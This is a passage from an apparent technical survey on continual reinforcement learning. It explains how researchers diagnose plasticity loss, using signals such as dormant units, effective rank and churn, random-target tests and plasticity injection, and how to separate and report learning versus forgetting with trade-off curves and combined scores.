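The measures in the previous section can show that an agent learns a task worse than a freshly initialized agent does, but not whether the cause is the network, a penalty on weight changes or poor exploration. To find out, researchers log measurements of the network's internal state and alter saved copies of the agent to see whether learning recovers.

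### The internal signals

The most common signal is the share of dormant neurons. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran a batch of observations through the network and gave each unit a score:

score = the unit's average absolute output / the average of that quantity across its layer.

A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. Suppose the five units in a layer have average outputs of 2.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.96 and 0.04. The layer average is 1, so these are also their scores, and the last unit is dormant at τ = 0.1 but not at τ = 0.025. Sokar and colleagues used a threshold of 0 to track dormancy during training and 0.1 in most tests of their remedy, while MEAL uses 0.01. Percentages of dormant units aren't comparable between papers that use different thresholds.

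A high dormant share suggests that the network is using only part of its capacity, but a low one doesn't rule this out. A tanh unit, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, has a slope of 1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02 if it outputs 0.99 for every input. Its incoming weights then barely change, but its score is high, so it isn't counted as dormant. A ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes positive inputs on unchanged. If its input is always positive, it behaves like a linear unit and the network loses some flexibility. *Calibrated Partial Resets* (2026) therefore tracks these linearized units alongside dormant ones. Some papers instead report the fraction of active units, which is the share of outputs above zero. This fraction and the dormant share need not add up to one. If every unit in a layer responds equally strongly to half of the inputs, the fraction of active units is 0.5 and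 the dormant share is 0.

The effective rank of the features measures how many independent patterns the last hidden layer produces. The experimenter makes a table of the layer's outputs, with a row for each observation and a column for each unit. Singular value decomposition splits the table into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. If a few patterns account for nearly all the strength, the effective rank is low. The network then represents many different situations in almost the same way, which makes it harder to learn different values for them.

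Papers compute this rank in at least three ways. Suppose a layer has four patterns with strengths of 90, 5, 3 and 2.

| Calculation | Result | Name |
|---|---|---|
| Number of patterns needed to reach 99% of the total strength | 4 | "Effective rank" in Klein and colleagues, "stable rank" in *Plasticine*, a software package |
| Exponential of the entropy of the four shares | 1.5 | "Effective rank" in *Plasticine* and in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (2026) |
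| Sum of squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength | 1.0 | "Stable rank" in *Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* |

One paper could therefore report a stable rank of 4 and another a stable rank of 1 for the same network.

Weight size is usually measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Klein and colleagues list several ways large weights might harm learning. For example, they can make the loss surface more sharply curved, so that steps of the usual size overshoot. In a network that normalises each layer's output, large weights can also slow learning, because only the direction of a weight vector matters. A sideways step of length 0.01 turns a vector of length 1 by about 0.6 degrees, but a vector of length 10 by about 0.06 degrees.

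Gradient size measures how quickly the loss changes as the weights change. Small gradients are normal once an agent has learned a task, so they are a warning sign only when the loss is still large. Abbas and colleagues found small gradients alongside a large loss in the Atari game Alien. Each time their agent returned to the game, its weights changed less during the first 10 million frames and its gradients were smaller, although the loss remained large. Fewer units were also active, which helps explain the small gradients, because a ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights.

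The usual gradient norm squares the slopes, so a few large ones can hide a collapse in the rest. Suppose 999 weights have a slope of 0.001 and one has a slope of 1. If the 999 small slopes fall to zero, the usual norm drops by only 0.05%, while the sum of absolute slopes halves from 2.0 to 1.0. Reporting both measures avoids this problem.

Churn is the unintended change in a network's outputs for data outside the training batch. If an update changes the weights from θ to θ′, then

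churn at observation x = output at x with weights θ′ − output at x with weights θ.

To measure churn, the experimenter saves the network before and after an update and runs both versions on a separate batch. For example, suppose a network has two weights, and its output at observation A rises by 1 for each unit increase in the first weight and doesn't depend on the second. An update that raises only the first weight, by 1, raises the output at A by 1. If the output at another observation, B, depends only on the second weight, churn at B is zero. If it rises by 0.9 for each unit increase in the first weight, churn at B is 0.9.

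Some churn is useful, because when a network that generalizes trains on input A, its output for a similar input B should change too. When the separate batch comes from earlier tasks, churn also measures how much a single update disturbs old behavior.

### Do the signals predict lost learning ability?

The signals often move as expected. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), networks that were losing plasticity developed more dead units and larger weights, and their effective rank fell. *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found rising dormancy and collapsing gradients late in the training of large, fully connected networks, but much less of both in large networks with many connections removed. However, *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* points out that any two quantities that drift steadily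 away from their starting values will look related, even if neither affects the other.

Sokar and colleagues trained a DQN agent with one gradient step per environment step, four times the usual rate, which produced many dormant units. They then trained this network and a fresh one to imitate a strong agent. The fresh network kept improving, while the old one got worse and its share of dormant units kept rising. The old network had become harder to train, but this doesn't show that dormancy was the reason, because its earlier training had changed its weights and features too.

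Their remedy, ReDo, is stronger evidence. At regular intervals it gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. On 17 Atari games, ReDo prevented the collapse that DQN otherwise suffered when it took more gradient steps per environment step. But *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning* (2025) found that ReDo could not restore learning ability in newer network designs, because the size of a unit's output often doesn't reflect how well the unit can learn.

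Lyle, Zheng and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest test of the signals in *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks*. They trained 128 DQN agents on simple decision problems built from image-classification data, varying the task, images, optimiser and random seed. They measured each network's learning ability directly, by training copies on made-up targets, and compared it with weight size, weight rank, feature rank and the number of inactive units. Each signal rose with learning ability in some problems and fell in others. For example, larger weights went with greater loss of plasticity when the images were photographs, but slightly less when they were handwritten digits. The correlations were weak throughout, and many problems showed none.

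Later work found more exceptions for each signal:

- **Weight size.** In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025), the weights of a deep linear network grew steadily although the network kept its plasticity. Small weights can also be a bad sign. As *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) explains, a dormant unit gets no gradient, so weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at each step, shrinks that unit's weights unopposed.
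- **Effective rank.** Klein and colleagues report that in learning from fixed datasets, the link between rank and performance depends on the learning rate and the type of unit. A collapse to a very small rank, however, reliably identified agents that had learned too little.
- **Dormancy and rank together.** *PRIME* (2026) trained agents to control drones that provide emergency communications. The weaker method, MAPPO, had 40–45% dormant units, compared with 10–18% for PRIME, but its feature rank was higher, at 9–10 against about 7. A variant of PRIME kept dormancy just as low as the full method, yet its return dropped abruptly partway through training.

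The PRIME variant shows a general problem with judging remedies by these signals. Resetting dormant units lowers the dormant share whether or not the agent learns better, so the comparison also needs a behavioral score.

A normal reading on one signal doesn't rule out other problems. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* describes networks that lost performance because the inputs to their units had shifted, even though weight decay had kept their weights under control.

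The curvature of the loss can't fully explain why an agent stops learning, although Lyle and colleagues think it matters more than any of the four signals they tested. Klein and colleagues describe an Atari experiment in which an optimiser designed to reduce curvature did so very effectively, but periodic resets earned more reward despite leaving the curvature much higher.

In MEAL, Tomilin and colleagues measured both AUC-loss, the shortfall in learning relative to the first pass through the tasks, and the share of dormant units in the policy network, and found that the two changed differently.

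| Passes through the ten kitchens | AUC-loss | Dormant share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.408 ± 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.166 ± 0.052 | 0.428 ± 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.201 ± 0.018 | 0.509 ± 0.022 |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that learning ability fell mostly early on, while dormancy rose more gradually. Part of the early jump in AUC-loss comes from its formula, which always gives zero for a single pass. In the fairer comparison between 3 and 10 passes, AUC-loss rose by 0.035, which is within the margin of error, while dormancy rose by 0.081, far more than its margin.

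The level of dormancy is also hard to interpret. About 52 of every 128 units were already dormant after one pass, yet the agent went on to learn most of the kitchens fairly well. A rule that flagged networks with more than 40% dormant units would have flagged this one from the first measurement. Dormancy is more useful for comparing an agent with its own earlier state than for comparing different agents or setting a universal limit.

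### Fitting random targets

Testing a saved copy of the network gives more direct evidence than any of these signals. Lyle and colleagues paused training every 5,000 steps, copied the network and trained the copy for 2,000 steps to predict made-up targets for observations in the agent's replay buffer. They then discarded the copy and resumed normal training. The targets were

target(x) = a + sin(100,000 × h(x)),

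where h is a randomly initialised network and a is the current network's average output. The large multiplier makes the targets for similar observations almost unrelated, so the copy has to learn them from scratch. Adding a keeps the test fair to the experienced network, whose outputs usually move away from zero as the agent earns more reward.

They repeated this with ten random functions and defined

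plasticity = baseline loss − average loss after the 2,000 steps.

Suppose the baseline loss is 0.50, and copies reach 0.05 at the start of the agent's training but only 0.30 later on. Plasticity has then fallen from 0.45 to 0.20. The difference, 0.25, does not depend on the baseline.

The agent doesn't act in the environment during this test, so poor exploration can't affect the result directly. But the result depends on the number of steps allowed. In the example Lyle and colleagues examined, later copies reduced their loss more slowly but did not get stuck at a higher level, so a longer test might have shown a smaller decline. Real tasks also have more structure than random targets, so a network that is slow to memorise noise may still learn a related task quickly.

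Nikishin, Oh and colleagues used more realistic targets in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection* (2023). They trained an agent on the Atari game Up n Down for 200 million frames, saved its policy every 10 million frames, and estimated the true value of the states that each policy visited. They then trained one network to predict these values for each policy in turn. This network took longer and longer to reduce its error, while a network that started afresh for each policy learned to predict the values every time.

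### Resets and plasticity injection

Another test is to continue training two copies of an agent, one with its last layers reinitialised. If the reset copy overtakes the other, the old weights were probably impairing learning. In 2022, Nikishin and others proposed resetting the last layers at regular intervals and relearning from the replay buffer. They attributed the problem to a "primacy bias", in which agents train too heavily on their earliest data. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, resets helped large dense networks but not large sparse ones, which is consistent with the dormancy and gradient size measurements.

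A reset also immediately changes how the agent behaves, and so what data it collects. Klein and colleagues cite research suggesting that some of the benefit of resets comes from better exploration. An improvement after a reset is therefore not clear evidence that the agent had lost plasticity.

Plasticity injection, which Nikishin and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids the sudden change. It freezes the last layers of the network (the head), and adds two identical copies of a new, randomly initialised head, only one of which can learn:

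output = old head (frozen) + new head (trained) − copy of new head (frozen).

Suppose the old head predicts 7.0 for some action and both new heads predict 0.3. The output is 7.0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 7.0, the same as before. If training then raises the trainable head's prediction to 1.5, the output becomes 8.2. The number of trainable weights stays the same, although the network gets larger.

Nikishin and colleagues tested this with Double DQN on 57 Atari games, using three seeds and 200 million frames per game. They injected new heads after 25, 50 or 100 million frames and compared the learning curves with those of an unmodified agent.

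| Game | Unmodified agent | After injection | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | Stopped improving | Final return doubled | Severe loss of plasticity from about 25 million frames |
| Space Invaders | Improved more and more slowly | Improved faster near the end | Loss of plasticity from about 100 million frames |
| Assault | Stopped improving | No difference | Exploration failure |
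| Robotank | Improved normally | No difference | No loss of plasticity |

In Assault, the game changes at a score of around 2,800, and the agent has to start using an action it hasn't needed before. A more trainable network doesn't help if the agent rarely tries that action.

Across games, injection helped more with more gradient steps per environment step and with higher learning rates, and less with larger networks. This fits the idea that injection repairs lost plasticity. But the game-by-game summary by Nikishin and colleagues probably overstates the gains, because it uses the best score from the three injection times, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

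A negative result is also inconclusive, because injection refreshed only the last two of the network's five layers and any damage in the first three would remain. In an agent with a separate output head for each task, the last layer is already new at every task switch, so an injection is informative only if it includes some of the shared layers.

### Reducing churn

Tang, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Plasticity Loss in Continual Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Churn*, link churn to the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix that records how strongly training on one observation affects the output at another. In the earlier example with no churn, its entries are 1 for A with itself, 1 for B with itself and 0 for A with B. The matrix's two eigenvalues, which measure the strength of its independent patterns, are both 1. If the entry for A with B is 0.9, the eigenvalues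 become 1.9 and 0.1, so a single pattern accounts for almost all of the matrix. An update for A then moves the output for B in the same direction and by almost as much, which makes it hard for the network to learn different values for them.

Tang and colleagues argue that task changes gradually reduce the rank of this matrix, which makes gradients more alike and churn worse. Their method, C-CHAIN, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss for churn on a separate batch. They tested it in 24 continual learning environments from four benchmark suites, including simple control problems, Procgen games and simulated robots. In most of these environments, it improved performance and beat related methods.

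This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed churn and learning improved. It doesn't prove that the change in churn caused the improvement, however, because by their own analysis the penalty also adjusts the size of the gradient steps, which could help by itself. Comparing the penalty with a carefully tuned learning rate would help to separate the two effects. Their main score is the agent's average performance on the task it is currently training on, so it measures learning and not retention.

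### Software for running these tests

*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides open-source code for studying plasticity in deep reinforcement learning. It includes 13 remedies for plasticity loss, including layer resets, ReDo, plasticity injection, layer normalisation, several weight penalties and the CReLU activation function. It logs six signals: the share of dormant units, the share of active units, two versions of feature rank, the change in the weights and the gradient norm.

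The environments in *Plasticine* range from single Atari games to sequences of tasks. In one sequence, the agent plays ten levels of a Procgen game for 2 million steps each. In another, a simulated dog learns to stand, walk, run and trot for 1 million steps each. Yuan and colleagues consider it an open question how to measure plasticity accurately. *Plasticine* doesn't list churn or a random-target test among its metrics, so users would have to add these. They could also diagnose an agent by applying the resets and injections in *Plasticine* to saved copies of it.

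A run can also be too short to show plasticity loss. Double DQN in Space Invaders didn't seem to suffer from it until around 100 million frames, while the standard Atari setting is 10 million steps, or 40 million frames if each step covers four frames.

### An order of checks

When an agent's learning slows, it makes sense to rule out simple explanations before testing the network. The following order of checks assumes saved copies of the agent, its optimiser and its replay buffer from several points in training.

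1. **Check that the slowdown is real.** Test the agent with more episodes and seeds, and make sure that the score has the same scale throughout.

2. **Train a fresh agent on the same task.** Give it the same number of steps. If it also does badly, the task may be too hard or the budget too small. If it reaches the same score at the same speed, the experienced agent may simply be near the best score possible for this algorithm.

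3. **Compare the training settings.** A learning rate or exploration rate that falls over the whole run will slow learning on later tasks even if the network is healthy. The optimiser can also cause trouble at a task switch. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients by the square root of a much slower running average of their squares. If a weight's gradient has been around 0.01 and jumps to 1, then with the usual settings its update ten steps later is about 6.5 times the normal size. Lyle and colleagues saw default Adam disable most of a network's units this way, and prevented it by changing the optimiser's settings. Training a copy with the original learning rate and a reset optimiser tests for both problems.

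4. **Switch off any protection against forgetting.** On a copy, set the penalty on weight changes to zero or unfreeze the frozen weights. If the copy now learns as well as a fresh agent, the protection was limiting it.

5. **Look at the data the agent collects.** Check whether it ever reaches the reward and which actions it tries. Then train the experienced network and a fresh one on the same stored experience from a successful agent. If both learn equally well, exploration is the likely problem, as in Assault. If the experienced network does worse, the fault lies at least partly in the network.

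6. **Test the network at several points in training.** Random targets show whether it has become harder to train in general, and plasticity injection shows whether this affects the actual task. Injecting at different times also helps to show when the trouble began.

7. **Use the signals to choose a remedy.** Many dormant units suggest recycling them, for example, and steadily growing weights suggest weight decay. Apply the remedy to a copy from before the slowdown and compare its learning curve with the original agent's. If the signal improves but the learning curve doesn't, look for another cause.

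## Combining the two measurements

Most papers on continual reinforcement learning lead with average performance, which combines what the agent learned with what it lost. Simple arithmetic separates the two.

### What the headline number contains

Rearranging the basic formula for forgetting, p(j,j) − p(N,j), gives

p(N,j) = p(j,j) − forgetting on task j,

and averaging both sides over all N tasks gives

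final average performance = mean end-of-task performance − mean forgetting.

This holds for every method and run because it follows from the definitions. Any two of the three numbers determine the third, so a table that lists all three contains only two separate measurements.

Here are two invented agents with the same final average.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X, end-of-task score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
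| Agent X, final score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Agent Y, end-of-task score | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent Y, final score | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Agent X forgets nothing, so its average is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Agent Y loses 0.7 on task 1 and 0.5 on task 2, a mean of 0.4 over three tasks, so its average is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Agent Y needs better protection for old skills, but that would not help agent X, which learns each task less well than the one before.

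Final average performance also depends on the length of the task sequence. In Continual World, fine-tuning averaged 0.10 on the ten tasks of CW10 and 0.05 on the twenty tasks of CW20, although forgetting was almost the same (0.74 and 0.73). In both cases, the agent could do roughly one task at the end, which is a tenth of CW10 but a twentieth of CW20.

### When the subtraction fails

The identity holds only if both means cover the same N tasks. Pan and colleagues divide total forgetting by N − 1 instead, which makes agent Y's forgetting 0.6, and subtracting that from 0.9 gives 0.3 rather than 0.5. Multiplying their forgetting value by (N − 1)/N before subtracting corrects this. With 20 tasks and as much forgetting as fine-tuning shows, skipping this step causes an error of about 0.04.

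If a paper sets negative forgetting to zero, the missing gains make the result of the subtraction too low. The full version is

final average = mean end-of-task performance − floored forgetting + floored backward transfer,

where the last term averages the gains and counts losses as zero. Wołczyk and colleagues report ordinary forgetting together with floored backward transfer, which makes it possible to work out the missing number. For EWC, these are 0.02 and 0.04, so floored forgetting would be about 0.06. For PackNet, they are 0.00 and 0.03, so floored forgetting would be about 0.03, although PackNet freezes its old weights and can't forget. Wołczyk and colleagues put such small values down to randomness in the tests.

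Relative forgetting turns the subtraction into a multiplication. Wang and colleagues show that, for a single task,

final score ≥ end-of-task score × (1 − relative forgetting),

with equality when the end-of-task score was the best the learner ever reached. They then apply the same formula to the averages as an approximation. For agent Y it works exactly, because mean relative forgetting is 0.44 and 0.9 × 0.56 = 0.5. It can fail badly when an agent learns some tasks much better than others. Suppose an agent learns one task to 0.9 and forgets it completely, and learns another to 0.1 and keeps it. Its final average is 0.05, but the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The averaged formula is therefore not a reliable lower bound.

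### What each method gives up on Continual World

The identity also splits the distance from a perfect score into two parts:

1 − final average = (1 − mean end-of-task performance) + mean forgetting.

The first part is what the agent never learned, and the second is what it learned and then lost. The table applies this split to the CW20 results of Wołczyk and colleagues. MAS and VCL are two more penalty methods. MAS penalises changes to a weight according to how strongly the weight affects the network's output, and VCL keeps a probability distribution over the weights and penalises changes to that distribution.

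| Method | Final average | End-of-task average | Never learned | Forgotten | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| A-GEM | 0.07 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| L2 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.02 | −0.71 |
| VCL | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.01 | −0.49 |
| MAS | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.52 |
| EWC | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
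| Keeping all experience (Perfect Memory) | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

EWC's average score is 0.40 short of perfect, and 0.38 of that shortfall comes from not fully learning the tasks in the first place. Eliminating its forgetting would therefore raise the average by only 0.02. Learning the tasks as well as fine-tuning does, without forgetting more, would raise it by 0.16. The other penalty methods have the same problem to a greater degree. For fine-tuning and A-GEM, about three quarters of the shortfall comes from forgetting.

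The identity has no term for learning speed. Fine-tuning and A-GEM have the same end-of-task average, but fine-tuning has higher forward transfer, with non-overlapping 90% intervals. A paper that reports only the three linked numbers would not show this difference.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. EWC lost 0.38 on the first task and no more than 0.09 on any other. The agent that kept all its experience lost 0.56 on the first task, 0.29 on the second, and almost nothing on the later ones, mostly because it had hardly learned them.

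End-of-task scores recovered this way can have small errors. Wołczyk and colleagues report forgetting of 0.07 in their summary but 0.05 in their task-by-task results for the agent that kept all its experience, so its end-of-task average could be 0.19 or 0.17. They also smooth some scores over five consecutive tests, and the identity is exact only if all three numbers come from the same tests.

### Why one point is not a trade-off curve

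Each row of the table describes one method at one setting. EWC's row comes from a penalty strength of 10,000, and a weaker penalty would have let the agent learn more and probably forget more. If method A forgets less than method B but also learns less, B might get the same results as A with a stronger penalty. To compare the methods themselves, an experimenter has to run each one at several strengths of protection and plot the results.

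The one-weight network in the first section gave a simple trade-off curve. Each penalty gave a different pair of losses on the old and new tasks, and a table with one row per method would include only one of these pairs.

Chaudhry and colleagues ran a sweep on image classification, with handwritten digits split into five tasks of two digits each. Their method, RWalk, combines the ideas behind EWC and Path Integral (PI), which bases a weight's importance on how much it reduced the loss during training.

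| Method | Penalty strength | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 75 | 80.3% | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| EWC | 75,000 | 79.2% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| EWC | 7,500,000 | 79.1% | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| PI | 0.1 | 79.3% | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| PI | 100 | 80.3% | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| PI | 10,000 | 78.5% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| RWalk | 0.1 | 82.6% | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| RWalk | 100 | 81.6% | 0.16 | 0.14 |
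| RWalk | 10,000 | 81.6% | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Across EWC's three settings, accuracy changes by only 1.2 percentage points, while forgetting falls by about a third and intransigence more than doubles. Someone who saw only the accuracy column would conclude that the penalty hardly matters. The forgetting figure is an average over the first four tasks, though, and the intransigence figure covers only the fifth.

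RWalk's results barely change when the penalty becomes 100,000 times stronger. Chaudhry and colleagues count this as an advantage because the method needs less tuning. But it also means an experimenter can't trace RWalk's trade-off curve by varying the penalty and would have to vary something else, such as the number of stored examples.

### How to trace and read a curve

The setting to vary depends on the method, such as the penalty strength for EWC or the share of replayed experience in each batch for CLEAR. Penalty strengths should be spaced by factors of about ten and include zero, which is equivalent to plain fine-tuning. For each setting, the experimenter runs the full task sequence with several seeds, holding everything else fixed, then plots mean end-of-task performance against mean forgetting, with error bars on both axes.

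This plot also shows the headline number, the final average. All points with the same final average lie on a straight line, along which end-of-task performance and forgetting increase by equal amounts. Agents X and Y from the earlier example lie on the same line, and X is at the end where forgetting is zero.

One CW20 run takes about 100 hours on an eight-core machine, so testing eight penalty strengths with five seeds each would take about 4,000 hours per method. However, Wołczyk and colleagues had already tried eight strengths each for L2, EWC and MAS to tune them. Publishing the scores for all eight would have given readers a rough curve without extra computation.

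One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the settings that no other setting dominates. In the digit experiment, RWalk with a penalty of 0.1 dominates PI with a penalty of 10,000, since their forgetting is equal but RWalk has lower intransigence. This RWalk setting doesn't dominate any EWC setting.

RWalk still looks like the better method. Suppose we train EWC networks with penalties of 75 and 75,000 and choose between them at random, with probabilities set to give an average forgetting of 0.16. Average intransigence would then be about 0.18, compared with 0.12 for RWalk. Chaudhry and colleagues don't give error bars for the sweep, so a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 between settings isn't enough to show that one dominates the other.

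On Continual World, PackNet dominates every other method in the table on end-of-task performance and forgetting. If forward transfer replaces end-of-task performance, PackNet no longer dominates fine-tuning. Fine-tuning's forward transfer is 0.01 higher, though this difference is well within the noise. Dominance also covers only the plotted measures, so it doesn't reflect that PackNet needs to know the number of tasks and each task's identity.

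The identity is also useful when a paper's summary leaves a number out. *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later method, ClonEx-SAC, reached a final success rate of 87% on Continual World, compared with 80% for PackNet, and forward transfer of 0.54, compared with 0.18. Unless ClonEx-SAC's average forgetting was negative, its end-of-task average must have been at least 0.87, so it learned the tasks better than PackNet. PackNet's forgetting is zero by design, so ClonEx-SAC matches or beats it on both learning and forgetting only if ClonEx-SAC also forgets nothing.

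A sweep can miss part of the front. Many methods minimise a weighted sum of an old-task loss and a new-task loss, and *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) points out that weighted sums can't find solutions where the front is flat or curves inwards. Suppose three policies are possible, with scores on old and new tasks of 0.9 and 0.3, 0.55 and 0.55, and 0.3 and 0.9. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced policy always has a weighted score of 0.55, while at least one of the others scores 0.6 or more. No weighting would select the balanced policy, although neither of the others dominates it. A gap in the middle of a traced curve may therefore contain better policies that the sweep missed.

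Keeping the strength fixed for a whole run can also underestimate a method. *Pareto Continual Learning* (2025) varied the weights on replayed old data and current data, and found that the best balance changed between training stages. Choosing the balance separately at each stage gave higher final accuracy than any fixed balance it tried. Because the best balance isn't known in advance and training a separate model for each candidate requires a lot of computation, the paper proposes a single model that takes the desired balance as an input.

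Researchers can compare whole curves with one number, the hypervolume, which *APEX* (2026) defines as the volume of the region that a set of points dominates, bounded by a reference point. With two measures, it is an area. The choice of reference point can change which method scores higher. Suppose method G can score 0.9 on old tasks and 0.2 on new ones, or the reverse, and method H scores 0.55 on both. Measured from (0, 0), G covers an area of 0.32 and H covers 0.30. Measured from (0.2, 0.2), G covers no area and H covers 0.12. A paper that reports hypervolume should state and justify its reference point, which could be the scores of an untrained agent.

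### How tuning picks the reported point

Suppose a sweep gave the following results.

| Penalty | End-of-task average | Forgetting | Final average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Weak | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.54 |
| Strong | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

Tuning for end-of-task performance would select no penalty, tuning for low forgetting would select the strongest penalty, and tuning for the final average would select the medium one. Researchers would then describe the method as forgetting little and learning moderately well.

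That choice could easily be due to chance. If each average comes from five seeds and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.15, the weak penalty would beat the medium one in about two out of five repetitions. The paper would then report forgetting of 0.28 instead of 0.11 for the same method. Final averages are often nearly flat around their peak, as in the digit experiment, so the tuning objective gives little basis for choosing which balance to report.

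Wołczyk and colleagues tuned each method's settings for final average performance, and their table reports the best setting they found. For L2 and VCL, that was the strongest penalty they tried, so a stronger one might have done better and the table could underestimate both methods. The best penalty strength also depends on the rest of the design. For EWC, it was 10,000 with a separate output head for each task but 1,000 with a single head.

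De Lange and colleagues also selected settings by average accuracy, even though they were studying worst-case accuracy. This is a reasonable way to show that a well-tuned method still has a stability gap, but it doesn't show how small the gap could be if the method were tuned for worst-case accuracy.

Picking the highest of several noisy averages also inflates the reported score, but rerunning the chosen setting with new seeds removes this bias. A stricter method is to tune and evaluate on different data. *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning* (2024) describes a procedure that draws settings at random, tests each on several shuffled versions of a tuning dataset, and evaluates the best one on another dataset. In reinforcement learning, this could mean tuning on one set of robot tasks and testing on another.

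An experimenter who tunes hyperparameters on the whole sequence gets to try it several times, which an agent in the real world can't do. *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues, 2024) allows tuning on only a fixed percentage of the experiment's data. In its experiments, DQN and SAC generally did poorly under this limit, while several methods for preserving plasticity did surprisingly well.

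### One score or two

De Lange and colleagues describe average accuracy as the standard single measure of the trade-off between stability and plasticity. After 20 tasks, the latest task counts for only 5% of it. Other proposals combine the two sides more explicitly. *TriRE* (2023), a paper on image classification, uses the harmonic mean

2SP / (S + P),

where S is the final average over all tasks except the last and P is the mean end-of-task score. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) proposes a similar harmonic mean for coding agents, plus a version with a parameter β that sets the balance. Values below 1 give more weight to plasticity, and values above 1 give more to stability.

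Applying several such formulas to agents X and Y gives contradictory results.

| Combined score | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Final average performance | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| End-of-task average minus forgetting divided by N − 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Harmonic mean of S and P, as in *TriRE* | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Ordinary mean of the same S and P | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Harmonic mean of P and (1 − forgetting) | 0.67 | 0.72 |

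The harmonic mean penalises imbalance, which is why its supporters like it, but it also gives more influence to the smaller number. That tends to be S, because the final score on old tasks is usually lower than the score the agent first reached on them. For agent Y, raising S by 0.1 increases the harmonic mean by 0.10, while raising P by 0.1 increases it by only 0.01. This may explain why *TriRE*, with high stability and low plasticity, got the highest trade-off score in its own comparison. An agent that learns little gets a low S as well as a low P, so the formula penalises poor learning twice.

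The parameter β makes the choice of weights explicit. With the usual formula for weighted scores and the values of S and P from *TriRE*, agent Y leads by 0.64 to 0.51 when β is 0.5, and agent X leads by 0.54 to 0.35 when β is 2. Reporting only one β would let that choice determine which agent ranks higher, without any new evidence about the agents.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues, 2026) compares gradient-based agents with neuroevolution, which changes a network's weights at random and favors the versions that earn more reward. Its combined score is mean end-of-task performance minus mean forgetting, which equals final average performance if both means cover the same tasks. The paper also plots the two measures, and gray lines connect points with equal scores.

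In some of Nisioti and colleagues' experiments, two tasks alternate, and the second reverses the effect of the agent's actions. An agent that masters the first task and never learns the second scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. An agent that fully learns each task every time but forgets the other also scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The researchers therefore added a rule that a method can't win if it learns only one of two alternating tasks. The rule excluded one of their own neuroevolution methods, evolution strategies, in two settings.

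Methods also rank differently on the combined score and the separate measures. Evolution strategies, which average many random variations into one network, had the best combined score in eight of the 18 settings, counting only clear wins over every gradient-based method. A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best individual networks and varies them further, had the highest end-of-task performance in ten settings but forgot more than evolution strategies in all 18. A table with only the combined score would hide the genetic algorithm's main strength, its plasticity.

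The scale of the scores is another reason to look at the raw numbers. In each setting, 0 corresponds to an untrained network and 1 to the best method's mean end-of-task return. Adding a stronger method would lower the other methods' scores without changing their order within that setting.

A single score is the right choice when someone has to make one decision and knows how much each task matters. Tuning and choosing an agent for a job both require one. The most defensible version is an average of final scores, weighted by how often each task will come up. Suppose a robot will spend 80% of its time on the latest of three tasks and 10% on each of the others. Agent Y would then average 0.78 and agent X 0.43. If the robot will instead spend 10% of its time on the latest task and 45% on each of the others, agent X would average 0.54 and agent Y 0.36. Ordinary average performance assumes that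 all tasks are equally common, which may be false.

Two separate measures are better than a single combined score when the purpose is to understand or compare methods and nobody knows how people will use those methods. Chaudhry and colleagues similarly note that when one model is better at keeping old knowledge and another at learning, the choice between them depends on the application. End-of-task performance and forgetting are good to report together because readers can subtract forgetting from end-of-task performance to get the final average, or apply their own weights if the paper includes the full score matrix. Papers should also report forward transfer, since neither number measures learning speed.

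### When old tasks never return

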